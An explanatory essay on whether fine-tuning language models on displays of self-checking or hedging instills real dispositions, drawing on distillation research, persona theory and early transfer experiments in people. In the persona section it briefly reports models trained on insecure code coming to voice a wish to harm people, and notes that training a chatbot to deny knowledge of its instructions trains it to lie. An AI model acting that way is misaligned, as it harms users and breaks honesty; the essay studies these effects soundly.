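# Does training on displays of a disposition instill the disposition itself?

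## The question and the terms it needs

Teachers and employers have long tried to build general qualities of mind by having people practise the outward signs. Schoolchildren studied Latin grammar to become better reasoners, and students still sign honour pledges meant to make them more honest. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do something similar. They produce examples in which a model admits doubt, checks its work or declines to deceive, and train the model to imitate them.

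Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes this practice openly. Claude generates conversations and responses that fit a written statement of its intended values, which the company calls a constitution, and Anthropic can use them to train later versions. Anthropic says in the constitution that it aims for safe and beneficial behaviour "across all circumstances". No set of examples covers all circumstances, so the plan depends on Claude learning something general from particular cases.

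Suppose developers train two language models on worked solutions containing the sentence "let me double-check that", and both models then write it in most of their answers. Before the training, each model corrected 10 of every 100 wrong first answers. Afterward, model A corrects 30 and model B still corrects 10. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) reports a real case like model B, in which a very small model trained on examples of this sort recovered from its errors in 7.5% of tests, compared with 10.5% for the original model.

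The sentence "let me double-check that" is a *display*, an outward sign of a disposition. A *disposition* is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across varied situations, including new ones and ones where there is a reason to act otherwise. For instance, a model disposed to check its work would tend to do so even when the user has asked for a quick answer. A *capacity* is the ability that a disposition needs to be effective, which in this case is the ability to find one's own errors.

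A reader can observe only the display of a disposition in a text, not the disposition itself. In *Critical Thinking Dispositions*, the philosopher Ennis compares a disposition to the brittleness of glass, which nobody can see until something strikes the glass. Ennis also warns that people can often feign a disposition when a test's purpose is obvious.

### Ability, inclination and sensitivity

Being able to do something differs from tending to do it. The education researcher Shari Tishman, whose example appears in Time's *7 Ways to Think More Strategically*, illustrates the difference by asking whether you could play a tune on the piano and whether you do play the piano. Many people would answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Similarly, most people can argue both sides of a case if someone leads them through it, but few do so unprompted.

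Perkins, Jay and Tishman (1993), in *Beyond Abilities*, describe a thinking disposition as a combination of ability, inclination and sensitivity to occasion. Inclination is the tendency to use the ability, whether from motivation, habit or policy. Sensitivity is noticing when to use it. Someone who checks their work well can find a mistake, tends to look for one, and notices which piece of work is likely to contain one.

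Training on displays could instill one of these without the others. For example, a model might acquire only the inclination to check its work. It would then review every solution but still judge wrong ones correct, because it could not recognize the errors.

The opposite gap also occurs. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested 14 openly available models by planting the same error in two places. In one version the error was in the user's message, and in the other it was in the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. Tsui called the difference a blind spot:

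blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80 times in 100 when the error is the user's and 28 times in 100 when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the 14 models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% without any training.

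So the models had the ability, at least for planted errors, some of which were trivial. Errors that models had made themselves were much harder to catch. When Tsui presented those as the user's, models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and the test can't show whether they lacked the ability to catch the rest or didn't use it. It also can't separate inclination from sensitivity, since "Wait" both marks the occasion for a check and starts the check. "Wait" is also a display, and because everything a language model has already written affects what it writes next, a display can sometimes help to bring about the behaviour it signals.

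There is also some evidence of poor sensitivity. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 worked answers from each of eight models built for step-by-step reasoning, and marked every point at which a model had reached a possible answer to a maths problem. More than 90% of the rechecking after such a point left the answer unchanged, and in most cases less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These figures alone are weak evidence of poor sensitivity, because rechecking a correct answer should confirm it. Stronger evidence is that the models rechecked more on easy problem sets than on hard ones, where errors are more common. Poor sensitivity may not fully explain this pattern, though, because on hard problems the models did more of their work before reaching any answer.

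Ennis objects to the three-part account because some people want to clear up a muddled discussion but do not know how, and others would gladly try if they noticed the muddle. Both groups have the disposition in the ordinary sense of the word, though Ennis grants that it isn't much use to them. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice. A teacher who hears that the disposition includes the ability may teach willingness and assume that students have also gained the skill. A developer could make the same mistake with a model, which is a good reason to reserve "disposition" for the tendency and "capacity" for the ability, and to test for both.

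### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjusts the weights to make the token that came next slightly more probable. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* credits this stage with general capacities such as language use, broad reasoning and knowledge of the world. Developers may then add a middle stage of training on specialised material, such as computer code or medical databases. Post-training follows and draws out particular behaviour, such as following instructions.

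The simplest form of post-training is *supervised fine-tuning*. The developer collects prompts and example responses, which often come from a stronger model, the "teacher". The model being trained, the "student", learns to reproduce the responses token by token, and its weights are adjusted more for tokens to which it had assigned a lower probability. Suppose 5,000 example solutions contain "let me double-check that". Those words are the same every time, so they are easy to learn. The text after them differs in every solution and depends on where the mistake is. The procedure rewards the student only for matching the text, not for finding a mistake.

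*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on responses it produces itself. The model might write eight solutions to a problem, and a grader marks the final answers. The developer then shifts the weights towards the solutions that scored well. A check that corrects a wrong answer raises the score, but merely announcing a check does not. The drawback is that if the answer "21" is wrong, the model gets a low mark for the whole solution and no indication of which step was wrong.

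Training examples can be *off-policy*, which the model copies, or *on-policy*, which the model produces itself. Thinking Machines Lab explains the difference with chess. Learning from off-policy examples is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but arise in positions a beginner seldom reaches. On-policy reinforcement learning is like playing your own games without a coach and finding out only whether you won.

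The distinction matters for self-correction because a student that copies a teacher's corrections practises on the teacher's mistakes. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it drifts further from anything in its training. Thinking Machines Lab also points to earlier work in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy.

Developers can combine the approaches through on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes the response and the teacher model scores every token. According to figures from Qwen3's developers, quoted by Thinking Machines Lab, this method raised a model's score on a set of competition maths problems from 55.0% to 74.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 67.6% and used about ten times as much computing time. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo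 and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have adopted the method. An experiment that only trains a model to copy examples is therefore weak evidence about models like these.

### Measuring what training does

*Transfer* is the effect that training has on tasks it did not include. Near transfer is the effect on tasks similar to the trained ones, and far transfer is the effect on dissimilar tasks. A pupil who practises two-digit sums for a month might improve from 60 to 85 correct out of 100 on those sums and from 50 to 65 on three-digit sums (near transfer), but stay at 40 on logic puzzles (no far transfer).

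John Dewey, in the chapter *Preparation, Unfolding, and Formal Discipline* of *Democracy and Education* (1916), attacked the doctrine of formal discipline, which held that hard study of almost any suitable subject produces far transfer. Dewey thought that a pupil who attends only to the look of the words in a spelling lesson may not even get better at telling geometrical shapes apart. He thought varied practice would transfer further, just as a game prepares a player for more activities than pulling weights in a gymnasium does. There is no agreed scale for the distance between tasks. For a model trained on algebra, a geometry problem is presumably near and a legal contract far, with many cases in between, and authors who report "far transfer" do not all mean the same distance. Machine-learning researchers describe tasks unlike the training examples as *out-of-distribution*, a term that is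 just as imprecise.

An *effect size* is the difference between the average scores of a trained and an untrained group, measured in standard deviations so that researchers can compare results from different tests. If the trained group averages 105, the untrained group averages 100, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.5. Researchers write it as *d*, or as *g* when they correct for small samples.

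An *active control* is a comparison group that does something equally engaging, so that expectation and attention are the same in both groups. If trained pupils gain 6 points, pupils who spend the same hours on quiz games gain 4, and pupils who do nothing gain 1, then the training accounts for 2 points, not 5. Language models have no expectations to match in this sense, but any fine-tuning can change a model, so the fair comparison is with a copy that has had a similar amount of other training. Matching everything at once is difficult. When Kang and colleagues cut training sets with different amounts of rechecking to 28 million tokens each, the set with the least rechecking covered 6,754 problems and the set with the most only 3,405.

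*Calibration* is the match between how confident a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. If a well-calibrated speaker gives 100 answers and says "80% sure" for each, about 80 are correct. Sadasivan asked Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, 100 questions on French cooking and found almost no relation between how confident it sounded and whether it was right. It sounded assertive in 53 of its 58 correct answers (about 91%) and 38 of its 42 wrong ones (about 90%).

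### Four possible results of training on displays

Suppose a developer fine-tunes one copy of a model on maths solutions that include self-checks. The developer fine-tunes a second copy, the control, on the same solutions without the checks, plus enough extra solutions to make the two training sets equally long. Training on the displays could have four results, which the invented figures below illustrate.

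| Result | New maths answers containing "let me double-check that" | Wrong first answers fixed in maths | Wrong first answers fixed in other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control copy, for comparison | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| No change | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| The form alone | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| A habit confined to similar situations | 90% | 30% | 10% |
| A general disposition | 90% | 30% | 28% |

A developer can tell *no change* from *the form alone* by counting the displays on new problems. A model can seem greatly changed on prompts that closely resemble its training examples but behave much as before on other prompts.

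*A confined habit* differs from *the form alone* in that the action follows the announcement and does its job. To tell them apart, the developer should measure the share of wrong first answers that the model goes on to correct. Overall accuracy is unsuitable because training can also improve first answers, which raises the final score even if checking is no better. Kang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the probability that the next answer is right given that the current one is wrong. The developer should also count the right answers that the model changes to wrong ones, because a model that corrects 30 answers and spoils 30 others is no more accurate after checking.

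A model that shows only the form may lack either the tendency to check or the capacity to find errors. Tsui's comparison helps tell which. If the model corrects an error in the user's message but misses the same error in its own reply, it has the capacity. If it misses both, more examples of the words "let me double-check that" are unlikely to help. Training can also supply the form while making the model worse at fixing errors, as happened with Sadasivan's small model, which fixed fewer than the control.

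*A confined habit* and *a general disposition* look identical on maths problems. Telling them apart requires tests of far transfer, such as finding errors in a contract, a travel plan or a piece of code that doesn't resemble the training examples. It also requires situations that discourage checking, such as when a user wants the answer immediately or has already praised the wrong one. Some of these tests should give no hint that they are tests, because of Ennis's point about feigning. Even then, an experiment only samples the possible situations, so it can show that a disposition is general only across the kinds of situation it tested.

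The same tests work for people. After signing an honour pledge, a student may behave as before, or talk more about integrity but cheat just as often. The pledge might also reduce cheating only in the exams it covers. To show that the pledge had made the student more honest, a researcher would need to find more honest behaviour in a situation it does not mention, where the student would benefit from lying and believes that nobody is checking.

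## Theoretical arguments for and against learning a disposition from its displays

### Practice in Aristotle and Ryle

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares virtues to crafts. People become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre, and in the same way they become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones. Nature supplies only the potential to acquire these virtues. A stone has no potential to move upwards, so nobody could teach it to by throwing it into the air ten thousand times. Practice can also produce the wrong result, since playing the lyre makes bad lyre-players as well as good ones.

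Aristotle then considers the objection that a person who does just acts seems to be just already, so the acts could not come first. He replies that an act can be correct without coming from the right source. A pupil may write a grammatical sentence by chance or at someone's prompting, but is a grammarian only if the sentence comes from the pupil's own knowledge of grammar. Virtue requires more than knowledge. A person acts justly only if they know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a firm and settled character. Aristotle holds that people come to choose this way, and acquire this character, by doing just acts often. He says little about how repetition has this effect, which is the step later arguments dispute.

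Aristotle also holds that people become brave or cowardly by acting in real danger and getting used to feeling confidence or fear. He compares those who only discuss virtue to patients who listen attentively to a doctor but ignore the doctor's orders. The distinction between acting and talking is harder to draw for a language model, because most of what it does is write. Redoing a sum is an act of checking even though it consists of text, while writing "let me double-check that" and moving on is closer to what the patients do.

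Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, distinguishes habits, which people acquire by drill, from intelligent dispositions, which they acquire by training. A recruit learns to slope arms by repeating the same motions until they are automatic, and each performance is a replica of the one before. Learning to read maps requires training, which includes plenty of drill, but the teacher also uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgment, so that each attempt changes the next.

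Ryle calls a habit such as smoking single-track because it looks much the same every time, whereas intelligent dispositions show themselves in indefinitely many ways. A marksman who hit the bull's-eye through skill can get near it again after the wind strengthens or the target moves, and he can advise his neighbour on how to allow for the wind. Words alone are poor evidence of a disposition such as belief. A skater who keeps saying that the ice will hold doubts it if he stays near the edge and calls his children away from the middle.

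According to Bäckström and Gustafsson's *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance* (2017), Ryle thinks intelligence is a matter of how well someone can meet varied demands, not an extra ingredient that turns ordinary behaviour into skilled behaviour. They quote his example of a child who can recite the multiplication tables from beginning to end but has only begun to learn them. A child who has learned them should also be able to work out how many toes there are in a room with six people.

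If a disposition is a stable tendency across situations, as Ryle held, a researcher can test for it through behaviour alone, provided that the tests vary enough. Aristotle would also require the right motive, since a just person chooses just acts for their own sake. Leaving motive aside is probably wise with language models, whose motives are even harder to establish than people's.

Ryle also describes a boy who learns chess without ever hearing the rules, by watching other people's moves and noticing which of his own moves they allow and which they reject. Supervised fine-tuning gives a model examples to copy but no feedback on the model's own outputs.

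### What copying examples leaves open

Supervised fine-tuning makes the example responses as probable as possible. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, write this objective as a sum over every example *i* and every position *h* in its response:

maximise Σᵢ Σₕ log P(token *h* of response *i* | prompt *i* and the tokens before *h*)

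P is the probability the model assigns to the token. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the tokens of a three-token response, it assigns their product, 0.36, to the whole response, and training raises that number.

The formula contains only probabilities at points that occur in the examples. Two models that agree at all of those points get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. Suppose that a teacher model says "I am not sure" in reply to every question about medieval history and to no others, and that the student also knows little medieval history. The student could fit these examples in several ways:

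- It could hedge on medieval history.
- It could hedge on any question that mentions an early date.
- It could hedge on questions that the teacher can't answer.
- It could hedge on questions that it can't answer itself.

Only the last of these is the disposition that the developer wants. More varied examples would rule out some of the alternatives, but a finite set of examples always leaves several. The outcome then depends on things outside the examples, such as what the student learned in pretraining and which rule it can reach with the smallest change to its weights. (A later section describes an experiment on preferences for cheese that turns on this ambiguity.)

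### A student that copies its teacher's doubts

In the medieval history case, the student might learn the right rule by luck, because it has the same gaps in its knowledge as the teacher. An invented example shows what happens when their gaps differ.

Suppose a teacher knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions, states those answers, and hedges on the other 20. A student knows 50 of the 100 answers, and which ones it knows is unrelated to which ones the teacher knows. The student therefore knows 40 of the 80 answers the teacher stated and 10 of the 20 it hedged on. Now suppose the student learns to assert answers to exactly the questions the teacher answered and to hedge on the rest.

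| Examples | What the student does | Questions | Student knows the answer | Student doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the teacher | Asserts | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Copied from the teacher | Hedges | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Relabelled by the student's knowledge | Asserts | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Relabelled by the student's knowledge | Hedges | 50 | 0 | 50 |

After copying, the student knows 40 of the 80 answers it asserts and 10 of the 20 on which it hedges, or 50% in each case. A user therefore learns nothing from a hedge about whether the student knows the answer. The student asserts 40 answers it doesn't know and hedges on 10 it does, but the training objective would not penalize where it hedges, because its imitation is flawless.

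To relabel the examples, the developer first asks the student each question several times and records which ones it reliably gets right. The developer then rewrites the responses to assert the 50 answers the student knows and hedge on the other 50. If the student learns this pattern perfectly, it hedges exactly when it doesn't know the answer, and its unfounded assertions fall from 40 to 0. It also asserts 30 fewer answers than before, so it may seem less capable to a user who values confidence.

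Relabelling also changes which general rules fit the labels. The rule "hedge where the teacher would" now gives the right label for only 50 of the 100 questions: the 40 that both models know and the 10 that neither knows, while "hedge when I don't know" fits all 100. The student may still not learn that second rule, because if most of its gaps are in one subject, hedging on that subject will fit nearly as well. The student also needs to be able to tell what it knows, and relabelling doesn't give it that ability. If later training teaches the student new facts, some of the labels become wrong.

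Assuming that the two models' knowledge is unrelated makes copying look worse than it usually would, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. At the opposite extreme, all 50 of the answers that the student knows are among the 80 that the teacher knows. The copied hedges all fall on questions that the student can't answer, so they carry information about what it knows. The student knows 50 of the 80 answers it asserts, or 62.5%, and makes 30 unfounded assertions. A researcher who tested only such questions could easily conclude that the student had learned to recognise its own ignorance.

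### How one mistake leads to another

The student in this example gives one short answer to each question. Long responses are harder to imitate, because an early mistake affects everything after it. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed this problem for programs that copy an expert through a sequence of steps, such as steering a car in a racing game. A small steering error can take the car to a part of the track where the expert never drove, so the program has no examples of what to do there.

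Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result in a simple form. Let *T* be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let *e* be the learner's error rate in situations that the expert reaches. Then

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + *e* × *T*²

The limit grows with the square of the task's length because the risk accumulates. By step *t*, the chance that the learner has already left the expert's path is at most about *e* × *t*, and from then on it may incur the full cost at every step. With one error per 1,000 steps, the extra cost can be as much as 10 for a task of 100 steps and 40 for a task of 200 steps.

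The limit is much lower if the learner also trains on situations that it reaches itself. In DAgger, the learner acts, the expert labels each situation with the action it would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the data collected. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most *u* × *e* × *T*, where *e* is the error rate in the learner's own situations and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If *u* is 1, the limits in the example fall from 10 and 40 to 0.1 and 0.2.

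The *e* × *T*² figure is a worst case that some problems reach but many do not. The lower figure requires that the expert can give good advice in any situation the learner creates, and that the learner can follow it with few errors. The expert must also be able to recover from the learner's mistakes, as when a model writes a wrong minus sign that can be corrected three lines later. If a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, as when a model sends an email it can't take back, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears.

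Self-correction matters here because it stops a mistake from spoiling the rest of a response. In some experiments, however, models that practiced correcting artificially inserted errors did not get better at correcting their own.

For language models, the danger depends on how well the student can match the teacher. Rohatgi and colleagues explain that if some setting of the student's weights would reproduce the teacher exactly, enough examples will bring the student's complete responses close to the teacher's, regardless of their length. The danger returns when no such setting exists, for instance when a developer trains a weak student on a strong teacher's text. In some such cases, the training objective selects a worse student even though a good one is available, and the gap between them grows in proportion to the length of the response. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no objective that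 sums separate token scores can avoid this in general. The hedging student is in a similar position, because it can reproduce assertions whose facts it lacks only by guessing.

Training on the student's own responses wouldn't by itself correct its hedging. In on-policy distillation, a teacher that knows the answer will score a confident statement of it high and "I am not sure" low, even though the student doesn't know the answer. The remedy is a target that depends on the student's knowledge, such as the relabelled examples or a reward that penalises confident errors.

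On-policy distillation can also suppress a display that the student rarely produced before. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a student that learns from several teachers, and counts the student's original version as one of them when training keeps the student close to it. Copying the teachers' text leads towards the ordinary average of their probabilities, while on-policy distillation leads towards a geometric average, in which one very low value has a large effect. Suppose the only possible responses are a hedge and an assertion, and the new teacher gives the hedge a probability of 90% while the original student gives it 0.01%. The ordinary average is about 45%, but the geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities of the two responses add up to 100%, is about 3%.

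### Inferring the author behind the text

A pretrained language model is biased towards some of the rules that fit its examples, and there is a good case that this bias favours dispositions. The arguments so far have assumed a student with no such bias.

During pretraining, a model has to predict text by a vast number of writers, and it predicts better if it infers what sort of writer produced the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model needs some representation of David's motives. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate *personas*. They argue that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and that chatbot users mostly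 interact with this character.

On this account, each training example is evidence that the Assistant is the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt. Almost anyone might say "I am not sure" once. But suppose that the examples contain thousands of hedges about medicine, law and cooking, that the hedges are stronger on harder questions, and that the speaker also admits mistakes and resists pressure to guess. A single trait, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, explains all of this more simply than a long list of unrelated habits. The model already has a good representation of honest people from pretraining, so adopting it may also be the smallest change that fits the examples. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes instead of producing new ones each time.

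Some arithmetic shows why the variety matters. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the odds are 1 to 100 that the Assistant is an honest character rather than one who repeats stock phrases. If each example is twice as likely to come from the honest character, ten independent examples multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to about 10 to 1 in favour of honesty. Examples that are equally likely to come from either character leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. Repeating one hedge in similar situations adds little evidence, whereas a hedge that puts the speaker at a disadvantage may add a lot.

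Di and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a student that copies text from several teachers. To predict the next token as well as possible, the student should average the teachers' predictions, weighting each teacher by the probability that it wrote the text so far. But these teachers are real models that produced the training text, while the Assistant's possible characters are hypothetical. Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of their idea, in which fine-tuning only updates the odds on different characters, is probably too strong.

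The account does explain some odd results. Models fine-tuned to insert security flaws into code went on to express a wish to harm people, which makes sense if the flaws were evidence of a malicious author. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising one for playing a bully in a school play.

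A display can therefore also teach the opposite of what the developer intended. If developers train a chatbot to reply "I don't know" when a user asks about its confidential instructions, they are training it to lie, and it may become more willing to lie elsewhere. Training it to say that it can't share them would keep them confidential without that risk. The copied examples in the hedging calculation have a similar flaw, because they show a character confidently answering 40 questions that the student can't answer. The student might infer that the character knows more than the student does, or that the character bluffs. Either way, the natural continuation on a new question is a confident guess.

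Even if a model correctly infers a disposition from its displays, it gains only the tendency to act that way, not the ability. Marks and colleagues point out that a fictional character may say that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know the real boiling point. Similarly, a novelist can write a convincing chess champion without being able to come up with the champion's winning moves.

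A model may also learn a trait as part of a role it plays in one context, leaving its usual character unchanged. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 versions of two small models to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user. Each version saw its examples under one of 15 system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation). They then measured how much more common the behaviour was under that prompt than under others. The gap tended to be larger for prompts that, before training, had put the model in a state further from its default persona, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

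In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would by default. When they then taught it to flatter the user, the gap was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 26.0 without the first step. This is fairly strong evidence that closeness to the default persona helps a behaviour spread. But a behaviour can spread widely without being a disposition in any interesting sense, as when a model acquires the verbal tic of mentioning goblins under every prompt.

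Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. They expect that much longer post-training could produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any persona. However, post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they didn't find that their account became less useful over that year.

### Where the predictions differ

| Argument | Prediction |
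|---|---|
| Aristotle on habituation | Repeated acts in situations where they are difficult produce a tendency that lasts. Talk about the trait does not. |
| Ryle on drill and training | Repeating a phrase makes it automatic in familiar situations. Correcting a learner's varied attempts produces a tendency that appears in other forms too, such as spotting someone else's mistake. |
| Underdetermination | Two models can match the same examples equally well and act differently in new situations. |
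| The hedging calculation | A student's hedges follow the gaps in its teacher's knowledge, and many of its confident errors are on questions that the teacher could answer. |
| Compounding error | An imitator gets worse as responses get longer. Practice on its own responses helps if mistakes are recoverable. |
| The inferred author | Varied displays also change related behaviour that the examples never showed, unless the prompts give another reason for the displays. |

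Several of these predictions could be true of the same model. It might infer that the Assistant is honest, start admitting mistakes without training examples of doing so, and still hedge on the wrong questions because it learned where to hedge from a teacher with different knowledge. Evidence that a trait has spread to new topics therefore doesn't settle whether it serves its purpose there.

The best test uses new questions that the teacher can answer and the student can't, like the 40 in the first row of the hedging table. The student will assert an answer if it has learned its teacher's pattern, but will hedge if it has learned to be honest about its own knowledge and can tell what it knows.

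## Laboratory experiments on transfer in people

### Formal discipline and James's test of it

Many nineteenth-century teachers divided the mind into faculties such as memory, attention, observation and reasoning. They believed that exercise strengthens a faculty as it strengthens a muscle, and that a stronger faculty works better on any material. This doctrine, which Dewey later attacked, was called formal discipline.

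The doctrine's defenders promised that training would give pupils dispositions as well as abilities. Joseph Payne, an English writer on education, held that well-taught arithmetic gave pupils habits of attention, orderly argument and accuracy, as well as satisfaction in truth. He expected experimental science to teach them to trust facts over other people's authority. Some authors went further and argued that the mind is a single unit, so strengthening one faculty indirectly strengthens the rest.

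In 1890 the American psychologist William James published an early test of the doctrine, with himself as a subject. He learned 158 lines of a poem by Victor Hugo over eight days, taking about 132 minutes in total. He then spent a little over 20 minutes a day for 38 days memorising the first book of *Paradise Lost*. When he returned to Hugo, he learned another 158 lines more slowly, in about 152 minutes.

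James suspected that tiredness had slowed him, so he persuaded others to try and reported four results. Two people learned faster after practising on a different poem, one by 70 seconds on an average of about 13 minutes and the other by 39 seconds on an average of less than 4 minutes. A third barely changed, and the fourth got slightly slower. James discounted the two gains because those people had spent about 15 days learning the first set of test verses, which was itself practice. Results from five people with no comparison group can't show that practice has no effect, but a large general gain in memory would have been hard to miss after 38 days.

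James thought that people who seem to strengthen their memory have really found better methods of memorising. A clergyman told him that memorising an hour-long sermon used to take three or four days and now took one careful reading. He used to learn a sermon sentence by sentence, but now took in the idea of the whole first, then its main divisions, then the sentences. That method would presumably help with any speech, but not with a list of random numbers.

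### Estimating areas and marking words

The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth (1901) ran a much larger set of tests, reported in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. They tested people on one task, trained them on a similar one until they had clearly improved, and then repeated the first test. They chose similar tasks because they thought it was already obvious that practice in noticing words would not help anyone follow a lecture on metaphysics.

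In their sample experiment, six people estimated the areas of paper shapes. They could look at a card showing squares of 1, 25 and 100 square centimetres but could not lay the shapes on it. They then made one to two thousand practice guesses on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, checking the true area after each one. They then retook the original test without learning the true areas. The table gives each person's average error after training as a percentage of the error before, so 100% means no change.

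| Person | Rectangles like the practised ones | Triangles, circles and other shapes of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| T. | 67% | 70% |
| Be. | 29% | 19% |
| Br. | 61% | 83% |
| J. W. | 111% | 175% |
| W. (2) | 26% | 118% |
| E. B. | 42% | 75% |

The median error fell by about half on the rectangles and by about a fifth on the other shapes. Two people got worse at judging the other shapes. Even on the rectangles, five of the six did much worse than they had at the end of practice, when they could check every guess. E. B.'s average error rose from 0.4 square centimetres in practice to 4.1 in the test.

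Thorndike and Woodworth also looked at whether accuracy at one size spread to the next. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres but only 3.1 for areas of 42, based on ten guesses at each. Chance alone would produce as many large jumps as this person's results contained about one time in eight, so those results are weak evidence. But chance was not a credible explanation for four of the six sets of results they examined. People could apparently become good at judging one area without becoming equally good at judging an area almost the same size.

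The results for weights were just as uneven. Two people, T. and W. (presumably Thorndike and Woodworth themselves), practised judging objects of 40 to 120 grams that differed only in weight. They then estimated the weights of everyday objects in the same range, such as a cup and a pack of cards. W.'s average error fell from 47 to 18 grams. T.'s fell only from 22.6 to 19.9 grams, and five of T.'s eight estimates got worse. Practice on short lines reduced W.'s errors on those lines by more than three-quarters, but W.'s total error on lines of 6 to 12 inches rose from 7.5 to 11 inches.

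The word-marking experiments came closest to the drills that schools used to train attention. Five people practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*. Before and after this practice, they marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and capital As scattered among other capitals. Thorndike and Woodworth found that neither the speed nor the accuracy gained in practice carried over fully to these other tasks, and that speed carried over better than accuracy.

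Drill in careful observation can make someone less careful, as happened in some of the longer trials, which each followed one person. W. spent about 250 minutes marking verbs and became 30% faster, with half as many errors. On other parts of speech, W.'s speed barely changed and errors rose from 15 to 50. After 27 minutes of practice at marking words that contained a certain pair of letters, W. marked words with new pairs 26% faster but made 28 errors instead of 12. These figures are rough because the pages used before and after training sometimes differed in difficulty.

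### The theory of identical elements

Although everyone had trained in the same way, one person's error on the new shapes fell by 81% while another's rose by 75%. If practice had strengthened a general faculty of discrimination, everyone should have improved on the related tests by similar amounts. Thorndike and Woodworth therefore looked for particular things that some people had learned in training and could use again in the test.

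Be., who improved most on the new shapes, had noticed a tendency to guess too low and had learned to correct for it, which works for triangles as well as rectangles. In the word-marking experiment, accuracy improved most clearly for words containing *s* and *p* and words containing *e* and *r*, on pages like those used in practice. Each pair shares a letter with the practised pair, *e* and *s*.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task probably improves another only where the two share components, which they called *identical elements*. Thorndike later gave the example of addition, which helps with multiplication because multiplying long numbers includes adding. Suppose a pupil spends 60 seconds on a long multiplication, 20 of them adding. If practice doubles the pupil's speed at adding, the theory predicts that the multiplication will take 50 seconds, because only the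 adding gets faster. A defender of formal discipline would have expected the other 40 seconds to shrink as well, because practice should have improved the pupil's general ability to calculate.

The theory is harder to test outside such simple cases, because researchers have to decide what counts as an element. Thorndike defined elements by activity in the brain, which nobody could then observe, and counted ideas about aims, methods and general principles among the most important. If "look for mistakes before you finish" is an element, then arithmetic, bookkeeping and contract law all share it, and the theory allows for much of the wide transfer that Payne hoped for. To test the theory, researchers have to name the shared elements in advance, because if they identify them only after seeing which tasks improved, they can explain any result.

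Thorndike wrote in 1915 that psychologists now took for granted the limited spread of training that had surprised them in 1901. The evidence did not justify so much confidence. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, call psychologists' grounds for rejecting formal discipline "rather scant". The main 1901 experiment on areas had six participants, the main one on words had five, and many of the others had only one or two. Thorndike and Woodworth, who ran the experiments, called the work rough and warned readers not to rely on individual figures.

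They also reported no untrained comparison group for areas, weights or lengths, though they did have one for three of the word tests. Eight people who took these tests twice without training needed 5%, 9% and 14% less time on the second attempt, but missed more words. Gains from repeating a test can be mistaken for transfer, so the missing controls are less of a problem for a claim that transfer is small than for a claim that it is large. The small number of participants is a more serious problem, because a general improvement of 15%, which a school might value, could easily go unnoticed among six people whose results varied so widely.

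### Teaching the principle

The American psychologist Charles Judd thought that transfer depends less on what two tasks share than on whether the learner has grasped a principle that covers both. In an experiment he described in 1908, fifth- and sixth-grade boys threw darts at a target under 12 inches of water. The target was not where it appeared to be, because light refracts, or bends, as it leaves water. Judd's team had explained refraction to one group of boys but not to the other. At first both groups did about equally well, since all the boys had to learn to handle the dart.

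The experimenters then reduced the water to 4 inches, which changed how far the target seemed to move. The boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly. The others made large and persistent errors, apparently because they kept aiming in the way that had worked in deeper water. But Judd didn't report how many boys took part, what they were told or what they scored, so the size of the difference is unknown.

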